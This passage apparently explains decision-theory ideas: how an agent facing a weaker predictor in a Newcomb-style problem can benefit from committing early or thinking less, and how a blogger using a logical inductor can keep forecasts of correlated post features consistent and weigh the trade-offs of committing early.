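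The other participant asked how the agent would know that the predictor is any good, and pointed out that with so much more computing power, the agent could simulate the predictor and do the opposite. The first participant replied that the agent could do this but had no motive to. The first participant also asked how the agent would know that committing early would help, and suggested that it could spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same kind. If it noticed the advantage too late, its best option would probably be to take both boxes.

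The second participant described how an agent could learn this over many rounds. The predictor tries to simulate the agent, and succeeds unless the agent runs a program that needs more computation than the predictor has. The agent can learn a rule such as "if I run no such programs and take one box, the box will be full". It then treats its own thinking as an action with consequences, and chooses to think less. The proposals are similar, but the second needs repeated rounds, while the first is meant to provide the necessary experience within a single deliberation. Neither participant gave a full proof.

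### A post with thirty features

The blogger with thirty yes-or-no features also has a deadline, and the features help predict one another. An inductor can keep her forecasts of the features consistent before she has settled any of them. For example, if every post has room for exactly three of seven ideas, the inductor learns to give the seven ideas probabilities that add up to about 3, even while it can't tell which three will go in. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any such sum that a program can write out quickly. With a universal inductor, she can also ask how likely X is if she writes for Alice, without first deciding the other 28 features.

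These forecasts don't determine which post she writes, because writing for Alice with X and writing for Bob without it are both consistent plans, and the inductor may settle on either. She also can't learn from the inductor which feature to think about next. The programmer had the same difficulty deciding whether to rework the data structures first.

Committing to one feature early makes the rest easier. If the blogger fixes her audience at nine o'clock, she no longer has to forecast it and can decide about X by asking what suits that audience. One reader who discussed the blog post suspected that people coordinate similarly, by making a leap of faith at some point and acting as though everyone already shared the plan.

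An early commitment can be a mistake. If her probability for X is 0.3 at nine o'clock, she will commit to Bob, leave X out and end up with a post worth 8 instead of 10. A few more minutes of thought would have prevented that with only two features, but with thirty she might spend the whole morning looking for the extra 2 in value and have no post at all.
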